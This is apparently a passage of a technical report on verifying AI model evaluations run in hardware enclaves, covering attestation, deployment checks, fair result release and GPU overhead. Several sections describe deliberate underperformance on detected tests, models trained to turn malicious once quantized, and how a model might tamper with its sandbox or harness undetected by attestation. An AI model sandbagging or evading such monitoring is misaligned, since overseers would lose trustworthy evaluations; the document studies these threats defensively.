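The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026), by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, warns that putting a program's measurement on the approved list does not remove any function the program has for exporting weights.

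The standard protects the builder's weights on a customer's machines, so a two-sided evaluation needs a second policy, controlled by the evaluator, to protect the test. The standard also requires the enclave to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop and wipe the key if the permission lapses. This suits a long-running commercial service, but in an evaluation it would let the builder refuse renewal to halt a test that seemed to be going badly. The parties should instead use a single permission that covers the whole run.

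### When the code is secret too

If the inference code and the scoring code are secret as well, neither side can carry out the full inspection in step 2.

Trask and colleagues start from the fact that even secret code, such as an unusual model architecture, consists of ordinary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side uploads its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. A tool called syft-restrict certifies that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allowlist, none of which can use the network. Each side reads the visible code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.

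Before the real evaluation, the rivals can exchange mock assets, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The evaluator can then write and debug its code without access to the real model's weights. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing costs do.

An allowlist is not enough by itself, partly because the software that enforces it can fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations. PySyft ran approved code inside the server's own process, where it could take over the server. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The Gemini pilot used a 0.10 version, which the advisory doesn't list as affected. Still, the case shows that human approval gives little protection if the reviewer misses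 something and no other barrier exists.

A permitted function can also do more than its name suggests. For example, older versions of PyTorch's function for loading saved models could run arbitrary code hidden in the file. *safepyrun*, a Python sandbox for code written by language models, therefore combines an allowlist with checks while the code runs (Howard, 2026). Howard describes the result as safe "(ish)". The checks block network access, new processes and writing outside approved folders, except inside functions that the user has marked as trusted.

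Even a perfectly enforced allowlist controls only which functions the code calls, and hidden code can build a whole neural network from multiplications and additions alone. An owner could hide a second, weaker model in the redacted part, or a detector that makes the real model perform badly whenever a question looks like a test. Keeping the questions secret makes such a detector harder to build, but test questions often have a recognisable style. The evaluator's hidden code could also encode facts about the weights in the permitted scores.

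The parties should therefore rely first on a sandbox that has no network connection, with a short, public program to pass out the agreed output, and treat the allowlist as a second barrier. The sandbox prevents hidden code from sending data out directly, but the code can still compute the wrong thing. In the pilot, the evaluator accepted that some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor allowlisted.

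*Attestable Audit* (2026; distinct from the similarly named work by Schnabl and colleagues) offers an alternative to redaction. The owner loads its secret code or weights into an auditing enclave, which runs agreed checks and issues a certificate for that exact file. An automated checker could read every line that redaction would hide, and the other side would see only its findings. This seems better than redaction when the parties can specify exactly what worries them, such as network calls, but deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect automatically.

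### Showing that the tested model is the deployed one

Regulators and customers care about the model in use, which may differ from the one tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators test it but before its release. A provider can also save money by quietly serving a smaller or more heavily quantized model.

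Such a switch is hard to detect from the answers alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, although the same approach had earlier reached about 98% for entirely different models. A statistical comparison of outputs detected quantization in the smaller models in less than 20% of trials. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, or mix the two models at random. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes output-only checks as having limited robustness.

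A hash gives a much firmer link. In the last part of the Attestable Audits protocol, the owner serves customers from an enclave too. This enclave downloads the audit's attestation from the log, hashes the weights it has received and shuts down if the hashes differ. For a prompt p and answer x, the customer receives an attestation

A_(M, p → x, R)

which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. Anyone who can read the server's source code can check that it really computes the hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes this kind of matching as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warns that current hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

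Serving every customer from an enclave may be too expensive or disruptive for some developers. They could instead prove that they handled a sample of requests correctly, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 1% of requests. If an auditor picks 300 requests at random after the provider has answered them, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The proofs also have to refer to the hash of the tested model, because otherwise the provider could run a different model on every request without being caught.

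*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a software check with lower overhead, in which the provider commits to the model's intermediate calculations as the model answers. The check added about 1% to a ten-second run of Llama-2-13B and had a detection rate of 96%. It does not prove that the whole calculation was correct, so it is better suited to routine monitoring than to a dispute between rivals.

#### Changes that a weight hash can miss

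Changing the precision is the riskiest of these changes. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2024) showed that someone can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. This is possible because many different full-precision models round to the same quantized one. One of the paper's models, based on StarCoder-3b, wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after a common 8-bit conversion, while its scores on general tests stayed close to the original StarCoder-3b's. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) exploits the same weakness with a newer training method.

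Quantizing an honestly made model usually has a small effect. Schnabl and colleagues measured 57.5% accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark at 8 bits and 56.2% at 4 bits, counting only valid answers. Their protocol can attest that the quantized model came from the original through an agreed conversion, and they treat an audit of the quantized model as a valid approximation for the original. This is reasonable if the model's owner has no wish to deceive, but a rival should insist on testing the model at the exact precision customers will get.

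The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, can change a model's behaviour without changing a single weight. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes it in the signature on each answer:

σ_inf = Sign(h(π, σ_in, σ_M, y))

Here π is the system prompt, σ_in the signed commitments to the inputs, σ_M the attestation of the model, and y the output. Changing any of them invalidates the signature.

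Models also choose their words partly at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a signed answer may not be the only one the model could have given. To reproduce it, a checker also needs the decoding settings, which control this randomness, and the starting state of the random number generator.

The choice to turn safety filters on or off, meaning the separate programs that block harmful requests or answers, depends on what the evaluator is measuring. An evaluator measuring dangerous abilities usually wants the filters off, to see what the model could do if they failed. The result doesn't show how often the filters would protect the public. An evaluator measuring harmful answers in normal use needs the deployed filters, and may need to repeat the test when the owner updates them.

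| Change after the test | Does the hash of the weights change? | What the signed result should include |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Hash of the weights |
| Lower precision | Not if the server rounds the weights after hashing them | Hash of the weights in the form that runs, and of the conversion code |
| New system prompt | No | Hash of the prompt |
| New or disabled safety filter | No | Hash of the filter and its settings |
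| Different decoding settings | No | The settings and the random starting state |

A new test after every change would be impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests a cryptographic audit trail that records each modification, so that an owner could prove that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one. But Egashira and colleagues made models look safe with adjustments too small to alter the rounded weights, so the size of the change in the weights is an unreliable measure of how much a model differs. The parties should agree beforehand which kinds of change require a new test, and a short retest on secret questions is a sensible minimum after any further training.

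### Stopped runs and unpublished results

A party that expects a bad result may switch off the machine, and one that receives a bad result may withhold it. Singh and colleagues, cited by Trask and colleagues, found that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best-scoring one. An enclave could have issued a valid signature for each test, and the published result would have been just as misleading.

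Trask and colleagues let the parties choose whether one or both of them receive the result. If both are meant to receive it, the party that controls the machine or its network connection can still try to read the score first and block the other's copy. This is hard to prevent, as Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017) explain in *Fairness in an Unfair World*. Cleve proved that when at least half of the parties may cheat, no general protocol can guarantee that either everyone learns the result or nobody does. Some party can always stop after learning more than the others. The same limit applies even if all parties have secure processors.

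Choudhuri and colleagues get around it with a public log that issues an unforgeable receipt for each entry. Adapted to a model evaluation, their method would work like this:

1. Each party sets up a small enclave of its own. These enclaves share a decryption key that neither party can read.
2. The evaluation enclave encrypts the score with that key and sends the encrypted copy to both parties. Each party has also chosen a secret random number, called a release token, and both hold a hash-like fingerprint of the other's token.
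3. Once both have confirmed that they hold the encrypted score, they exchange tokens.
4. Each party's enclave decrypts the score only if it receives proof that both tokens appeared in the public log before an agreed deadline.

A party that quits before the exchange learns nothing. A party that quits after receiving the other's token has to post both tokens to the log to read the score. The other party can then copy the tokens and read the score too, so the honest party must watch the log until the deadline. The small enclaves don't run the model, so they don't need GPUs.

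Two companies could use existing logs of website certificates for this purpose, but rival states may not accept a log controlled by either state or by a company in either country. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) covers the case in which the parties cannot all read and write the same log.

Fair delivery does not oblige anyone to publish, so both parties have to agree to publication before the run. They can sign a public entry that states the number of planned runs and the date and form of publication, and includes cryptographic commitments to the model, test and scoring code. The enclave would not start without a receipt for this entry. Everyone could then see if a result was missing, and a model owner that tried 27 versions would leave 27 entries. The evaluator can also enforce the number of runs, since it has to release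 the key to its test for each one.

An outsider cannot tell a deliberate shutdown from a power failure. The protocol should therefore set a deadline for repeating an interrupted run with the same files. If the parties miss it, they should record the run as abandoned and note who controlled the machine. Withholding partial scores also helps, because anyone who stops the test then does so without knowing how it is going. An owner that has already tested its model privately may still guess the outcome and refuse to take part, and only a contract or a regulator can prevent that refusal.

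The surest way to prevent selective publication is for the enclave to send the signed result straight to the public log, as in Attestable Audits. This also stops an evaluator from publishing only the results that embarrass its rival. If publishing the detailed scores would be dangerous, as with a test of weapons knowledge, the enclave can post a commitment to the full result and send the result itself to a regulator that both sides named beforehand.

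## Checking what remote attestation proves

Each side must check an attestation report from the machine before it releases a key. The report is only a few kilobytes long, but it is hard to know what each field should contain and which claims no field can support.

### From the chip factory to the verifier

On a processor with AMD's SEV-SNP, a report comes about in six steps.

1. AMD burns unique secret numbers into each chip during manufacture.
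2. The chip derives a signing key from those secrets and the version numbers of its own firmware, so a chip running older firmware signs with a different key.
3. AMD publishes a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key vouches for the intermediate one.
4. When the host starts the enclave, the chip hashes the contents of its initial memory. This is the launch measurement. Each layer of software then hashes the next one before handing over control, from the virtual machine's firmware through the kernel to the application.
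5. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Software in the enclave hashes the nonce together with the enclave's public key and puts the result in a 64-byte field, the report data.
6. The chip signs the report, including the report data, which it does not interpret.

The measurements in step 4 accumulate in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. If a register holds the value m, loading another layer changes it to

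m′ = H(m ‖ H(layer))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A different layer, or the same layers in a different order, gives a different final value, and only a restart can take the register back. Intel TDX has one register for the launch image and four for whatever loads later. AMD's report covers only the launch, so later layers usually go into a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in ordinary PCs.

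Intel also uses two components to produce a signed report, which it calls a quote. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the TDX Module, Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines, produces an unsigned report. The Quoting Enclave, a small separate enclave on the same machine, then signs the report with an attestation key. Another key, which Intel certifies for that particular machine, authenticates the attestation key.

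### Adding the GPU's report

An Nvidia GPU produces its own attestation report, independently of Intel and AMD. At each boot, it creates a new attestation key, derived partly from measurements of its hardware, and signs the public half with an identity key built into the device. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to Nvidia's certificate and checks for revocations with an online Nvidia service. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for those versions and compares each with the corresponding measurement in the report.

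A verifier who receives separate reports from an enclave and a confidential GPU can confirm that both are genuine, but not that the enclave is using that GPU. The host could pass along a report from a GPU in another rack while the enclave sends the weights to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host can read. Putting the same nonce in both reports does not prevent this, because the host can forward the nonce to the GPU in the other rack.

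The enclave should therefore check the GPU itself, over the same encrypted link that will later carry the weights. The processor has measured the program that does this, so a party that has read the program's code knows that the enclave will not load a model without a valid GPU. A party that wants direct evidence can have the enclave include a hash of the GPU's report in the enclave's own report data. When a model needs eight GPUs, the program must check all eight and the links between them.

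Schambach and colleagues use a third enclave to check both reports. A module in the virtual machine's kernel collects the reports and sends them to an attestation service in that enclave, which issues a key only if both pass. This is convenient for a company with many machines, but for a single evaluation it adds one more program that both sides have to read.

### The verifier's checklist

| Check | What to compare | Mistake it catches |
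|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | Every signature from the report up to the vendor's root key, for the processor and each GPU | Accepting a report that somebody made up on an ordinary server |
| Revocation | The vendors' current lists of withdrawn certificates | Trusting a genuine chip whose key has leaked |
| Minimum firmware version | The versions certified along with the signing key | Trusting a genuine chip with a known, already repaired flaw |
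| Debug mode off | The debug setting in the processor's report and the confidential mode in the GPU's | Sending secrets to an enclave that the host can inspect |
| Reference values | Every measurement, including those of configuration files | Running different software from what the parties approved |
| Freshness | The verifier's own nonce | Accepting an old report from an enclave that no longer exists |
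| Channel key | The key in the report data and the key on the connection | Checking one machine and sending secrets to another |

Experienced engineers miss these checks. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from its audit of the enclaves in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages for AI features. Meta's verifier relied on the patch level that the firmware reported instead of reading it from AMD's certificate, so an outdated machine could have passed as a current one. The verifier also sent no nonce, so an attacker who had once stolen a session's keys could have kept replaying the same attestation report indefinitely.

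Two other findings involved data that the measurement left out. The system loaded a configuration file after the chip had measured the software, and an attacker could have used that file to inject code into a running program. The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which the host uses to describe hardware to the virtual machine at start-up. A malicious host could have listed a fake device there and used it to read memory. Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave should never trust data outside its measurement.

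A verifier can also contain a check that doesn't work. Cocos AI, an open-source confidential computing system for AI workloads, accepted AMD reports whose report data was empty or missing, which made the channel-key check useless. The parties can find errors like this before the run by testing their verifiers with reports that should fail, each with one fault: an old nonce, the debug setting switched on, a wrong key, or an empty field.

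The whole checklist assumes that nobody can forge an attestation report. In September 2026, two research teams did. XCA used software alone on AMD machines (*Mior*, 2026), and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used a device on the memory bus of an Intel machine (*DDRop*, 2026). Both parties should check the latest revocation lists and firmware advisories on the day of the run, since those from the day they signed the contract may be out of date.

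### Why a hash needs source code

A matching reference value identifies the software but doesn't show what it does. If the host supplies both the software and the reference value, the comparison will succeed even if the software copies every test question to the host.

This is why both parties read the source code and build the software themselves. But compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because build tools insert timestamps or process files in varying order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that not everyone has to rebuild the software, because one honest person who does so and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

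Outsiders cannot independently check some layers. Nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild the processor's microcode or the firmware of its security processor, and the reference values for the GPU's firmware come from Nvidia itself. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company cannot prepare a special version for one victim. That deals well with a dishonest host, but it does not help a state that suspects the chip maker.

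Higher layers can be closed too, depending on the host. In the Gemini pilot, Google published the source of the enclave's operating system and its reference values, but outsiders could not reproduce individual builds because the build requires Google's private signing keys as an input. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google also builds its virtual machines' firmware with a proprietary toolchain from its own version of the public code.

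Trask and colleagues designed their procedure so that each participant checks the attestation report without a central service, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified it. Google also owned the model and the machine. The evaluators knowingly accepted this arrangement, which may have been reasonable for a first trial between partners. A rival should insist on the processor's original report and check it with its own software.

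### What a valid report leaves open

Even if the report passes every check and both parties have rebuilt all the software they can, the software may still have bugs. In November 2026 an attacker took over an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that runs open models inside enclaves. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, traces the break-in to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang has an administrative route for updating weights that can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had never set a password on that route, and a second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request reach it.

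NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. The vulnerable program was part of the attested software, so a customer who compared the launch measurement with the reference value during the attack would have found a match.

An administrator can also have legitimate access to a confidential virtual machine. Many cloud providers manage their machines with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues note that its administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. This access does not change the launch measurement. They therefore give decryption keys only to the application, after a separate check, and disable the kernel's memory-dump functions. For a one-off evaluation, it is simpler to leave the remote-access software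 out of the image.

Management tools outside the enclave need the same attention. In June 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the control interface of Phala, another enclave provider, to add a malicious script to customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says that the script may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. Customers who had checked their machines only before the change would have had no reason to suspect anything.

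The weights usually arrive after launch, as they did in the Gemini pilot, so the launch measurement is the same whichever model the owner sends. Only the later comparison with the owner's commitment shows which weights the enclave loaded.

No signature can prove that the questions measure what the evaluator claims. An ordinary attestation report also gives no reliable evidence of where the machine is, which matters because a host with physical access can attempt attacks that are impossible remotely.

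### Would attestation catch a model that tampers with its sandbox?

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test very capable models, for example on hacking, but the mechanism they propose is mostly wrong for today's enclaves. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that runs the test), the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop at once.

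A launch measurement records what the machine loaded. If a model later rewrites part of its harness, the measurement doesn't change, so a new report will still contain the original, correct value. The altered files would cause a mismatch only if the machine restarted from them.

Run-time measurement comes closer to what the suggestion requires. The kernel can hash each program before running it and add the result to one of the registers, so a modified program would leave a permanent trace. But the kernel records only what someone has configured it to measure. A model that exploited a memory bug in a running program would add no entry, just as the attacker at NEAR AI could run code without changing the launch measurement. The registers also don't cover weights in the GPU's memory.

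Schambach and colleagues add a kernel module that hashes the running application and sends a signed hash to the attestation service. This protects the keys, because the service releases them only after a successful check. It is less useful against a model that has already taken control of the kernel, because the model could make the module keep sending the old hash.

A mismatch also doesn't stop anything by itself, because somebody has to request a report, compare it and cut the power or withhold a key. An evaluator that expects tampering should put the model's sandbox in one virtual machine and the harness and monitoring software in another, so that breaking out of the sandbox does not give the model control of the monitor. The harness should also hash the weights before and after the run. This would reveal a lasting change, but not one that the model reversed before the second hash.

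### Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

A party can check an attestation report correctly and still send its secrets to the wrong machine. Most enclaves communicate over TLS, the protocol that protects websites. In the opening exchange, or handshake, a website proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on session keys. Attested TLS puts the report into this handshake, often inside the certificate.

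In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that attested TLS protocols check a server's software but not its identity. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect a connection to any enclave in the world that runs the same software. They call this a diversion attack. If the attacker has broken into just one such enclave, every client of that software is at risk.

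A second attack works even when the client does check the server's identity. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, call it a relay attack, and the CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws, refers to this one. The developers of Cocos AI set out how it works against their own product in Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*:

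1. The client sends a nonce, and the attacker intercepts it and forwards it to the genuine enclave.
2. The enclave makes a new key pair and obtains a report whose report data is SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). It sends back a certificate containing the report.
3. The attacker, who has somehow extracted the enclave's private key, uses it to complete the handshake with the client.
4. The client finds a valid signature, the right measurements, its own nonce and the expected public key. It then encrypts its data with session keys that it shares with the attacker.

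This is possible because the client and server derive the session keys from a shared secret, not from the key in the certificate. The client sends a value gˣ, the server sends gʸ, and both compute the secret gˣʸ. The report covers the certificate's key but not gˣʸ. Sardar and colleagues tested seven possible contents for the report data with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven tied the report to the shared secret.

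In Meta's original design the report data held only the client's nonce. An attacker could relay the nonce to a genuine enclave and return the report without stealing any key. Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key, which puts it in the same position as Cocos AI.

#### Affected products

| Product | Affected versions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | No patch when the CVE entry appeared in March 2026 |
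| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Before 1.16.0 | Advisories in July and September 2026 |
| Privasys enclave system | Before tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 | Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |
| Privasys client software | Before 0.5.0 | As above |
| Prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | All | Archived in July 2026 |
| Meta's private processing for WhatsApp | Original and updated specifications | Still vulnerable in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues |

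NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists the version numbers for Cocos AI. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists those for Contrast, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) list those for Privasys.

#### How serious the flaw is

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than several well-known attacks on the hardware itself. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, take this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores alone are weak evidence for that. To exploit the flaw in Cocos AI, an attacker must first extract a private key from the enclave, and NVD lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit instructions a processor runs before confirming they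 are needed) as ways to do it. The attacker may well need one of the lower-scoring hardware attacks to get that key.

The attacker could also guess the key if the enclave generated it from poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which a random-number instruction could return such numbers and still signal success.

The Gemini pilot's design relies on the same assumption, since its report attests to a public key that the enclave generates at startup. That was adequate if the matching private key stayed inside the enclave, but a model owner has more to lose than a WhatsApp user, and a single leaked key could expose the weights.

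#### The repair

Sardar and colleagues propose adding to one of the handshake messages a value that ties the report to the keys protecting the handshake. They believe that no design of this kind can tie the report to the keys that protect the data sent afterwards, so they recommend finishing the handshake before attesting. The enclave can then include in its report a value derived from the session's secret. An attacker in the middle has two sessions with different secrets, so a report from one session does not match the other.

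The drawback, as Miladinovic and colleagues note, is that some data can flow before the check is complete. This hardly matters in a model evaluation, because the parties can wait for the report before they send any secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for software that is hard to change. The tool attests that the server's half of the key exchange originated inside the enclave, and it holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

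Attesting after the handshake does not by itself stop diversion, because the other end may be a genuine enclave that the attacker has already broken into. The client also needs to know which machine it should be connected to. AMD's reports contain a chip identifier, so two parties planning a single run on one machine can add that identifier to their checklist, but they must first get it from a source they trust. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with, and proposes that machines prove which organisation they belong to.

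### How private inference services are checked in practice

Several companies now sell private inference, in which a customer's prompts go to a model inside an enclave. Miller reviewed these services in November 2026, after a security researcher had planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then cut off three providers, apparently including Phala. The attacker got into Phala's server through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. The server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the enclave was not protecting the prompts. The image for an evaluation should contain no bypass mode, because somebody may forget to turn it off.

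Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, a reseller of private inference. In that audit, zkSecurity reviewed dstack, a component all three rely on, in 2025. Volunteers do the rest of the checking. They compare attestation reports with the public source code and look for anything the host could change without altering a measurement.

The volunteers are often good, but they miss things. One company, teemoon, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected those routes from outside requests. It did not notice that one route could run code or that the proxy had a hole, both of which the attacker used.

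*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes a program that protects each prompt on its way in by encrypting it to a key carried in the Intel attestation. The key for encrypting the answer, however, travelled in an ordinary header that Venice's server rewrote on every request, so anyone in control of that server could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the problem. A model evaluation would have the same weakness if the parties checked the key that protects the test questions but not the one that protects the results.

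Professional reviewers can miss attacks too. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack in Meta's system, and Miladinovic and colleagues attribute this to a review without formal methods such as ProVerif. Two rivals have an easier task than these companies, which change their software every few weeks. The rivals can freeze one image, have separate teams attack it, check the connection protocol with a formal tool, and use that exact image once.

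## Estimating speed and cost on confidential GPUs

Before the run, both parties need to know how many GPUs to rent and for how long. In published measurements, running a model in an enclave slows it by anywhere from about 1% to more than 100%. Most of that variation comes from differences in serving software and test design, so the parties can roughly estimate the slowdown for their own run.

### Where the time goes

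A confidential GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed because it works on unencrypted data in its own protected memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured large matrix multiplications on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8% of the usual speed. The delays arise when data or commands travel between chips.

Normally a GPU fetches data straight from the processor's memory, but it cannot read an enclave's encrypted memory. The processor therefore encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in a staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. The processor must also encrypt every launch, a command for the GPU to run one small operation. The figures below come from Yin and Wang for the B300 and from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* for the B200.

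| Operation | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication (B300) | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s |
| Copying from processor to GPU (B300) | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Launching one operation (B200) | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Bulk reading between four GPUs (B200) | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s |
| One short write between GPUs (B200) | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

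Twelve microseconds is very little, but a model may need hundreds of launches for each step of text generation, in which it writes one token for every question it is working on. The extra time per step is roughly

extra time = number of launches × 12.25 µs

vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, made about 185 launches per step when running Qwen3.5-9B on one B200. The formula predicts 2.27 milliseconds of extra time, and the measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28.

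The remedy is to record the whole sequence of operations once, as a "CUDA graph", and replay it with a single launch. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made generation 2.41 times slower without a graph and 1.04 times slower with one.

Yin and Wang found a different cause in vLLM. When they profiled a 27-billion-weight model on a B300, almost the entire slowdown came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each taking 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. Their model was larger and answered 128 questions at a time instead of eight, which may be why launches mattered less. In both cases, the software loses time by crossing between processor and GPU too often.

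Waiting can add even more delay than the crossings themselves. After each step, the processor reads back the new tokens. It normally does this in the background while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program that schedules the work, so the GPU idles. According to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), the serving programs TensorRT-LLM and SGLang now have a fix that hands the copy to a separate worker so the scheduler can continue.

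### The Blackwell benchmark

The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200). The B200 benchmark covers the widest range of conditions. The company Confidential.ai ran each model with confidential mode (Intel TDX and the GPU's own protection) on and off, using the same disks and one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s.

| GPUs | Model and software | Throughput lost |
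|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| 1 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design rules out overlapping steps | 1.7–2.8% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B, SGLang with the fixes | Under 1% in the main test; 6.5% at worst |
| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), with the fixes | 1.5% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, with the fixes | 2.8–3.6% |

These figures are losses of throughput, the number of tokens written per second. Other sources give the increase in running time, which is a larger number for the same slowdown. A 35% loss of throughput makes a run 54% longer.

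Latency followed the same pattern. For Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, with 64 questions at a time, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds and the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. For Nemotron, with 16 questions at a time, the time per token rose only from 12.36 to 12.69 milliseconds, and the wait for the first token from 1,058 to 1,114 milliseconds.

With several GPUs, fixing the software does not remove all of the slowdown. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a large model, splits each matrix among the GPUs, so they have to combine their partial results at every layer. Blackwell encrypts that traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and still gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. An evaluator with a model of that size could therefore rent half the machine and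 pay little more than half the price for the same evaluation.

#### How the test changes the loss

Answer length affects the slowdown most. On eight GPUs, with 1,024-token prompts and 32 questions at a time, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, 10.1% at 512 tokens, 7.0% at 1,024 and 1.1% at 2,048. The GPUs exchange far more data when processing a prompt, because they handle all its tokens together, than when generating each token of the answer. A longer answer therefore spreads the slowdown from the prompt over more output. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, and repeated runs at 2,048 tokens put the loss nearer 3%.

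A multiple-choice test with one-token answers could lose more than 14%. This is rarely a practical problem, since such tests finish quickly anyway.

On one GPU, running more questions at a time (a larger batch) reduces the slowdown from confidential mode, because the fixed delays are spread over more tokens. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 and found that confidential mode added 73.9% to the time between tokens with one question at a time, but 35.2% with 64. On eight B200s with the fixes, larger batches instead increased the loss, from zero with up to eight questions at a time to 5.4% with 64 or more, because the GPUs spent more of each step exchanging encrypted data.

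The speed loss can grow or shrink as prompts get longer. For MiniMax-M2.7, with the attention part of the model split between GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran without that split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

Nvidia reports similar figures for its own hardware. In its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Qwen3.5-397B lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput on a B300 server with patched software. Verma and Drean found larger slowdowns in some setups, even though they work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. On Blackwell, the time between tokens rose by anywhere from about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode to over 100% with standard vLLM and few questions at a time. The low figures are therefore believable, but only for adapted software. The parties should time a short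 trial with their exact image, using a public model of similar size.

### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

Early results on Hopper gave the impression that confidential computing adds almost no overhead on GPUs. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5% for the Gemini pilot, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements of the pilot. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and Zhou, 2024) also reports less than 5% for most typical queries, and almost none for large models with long inputs.

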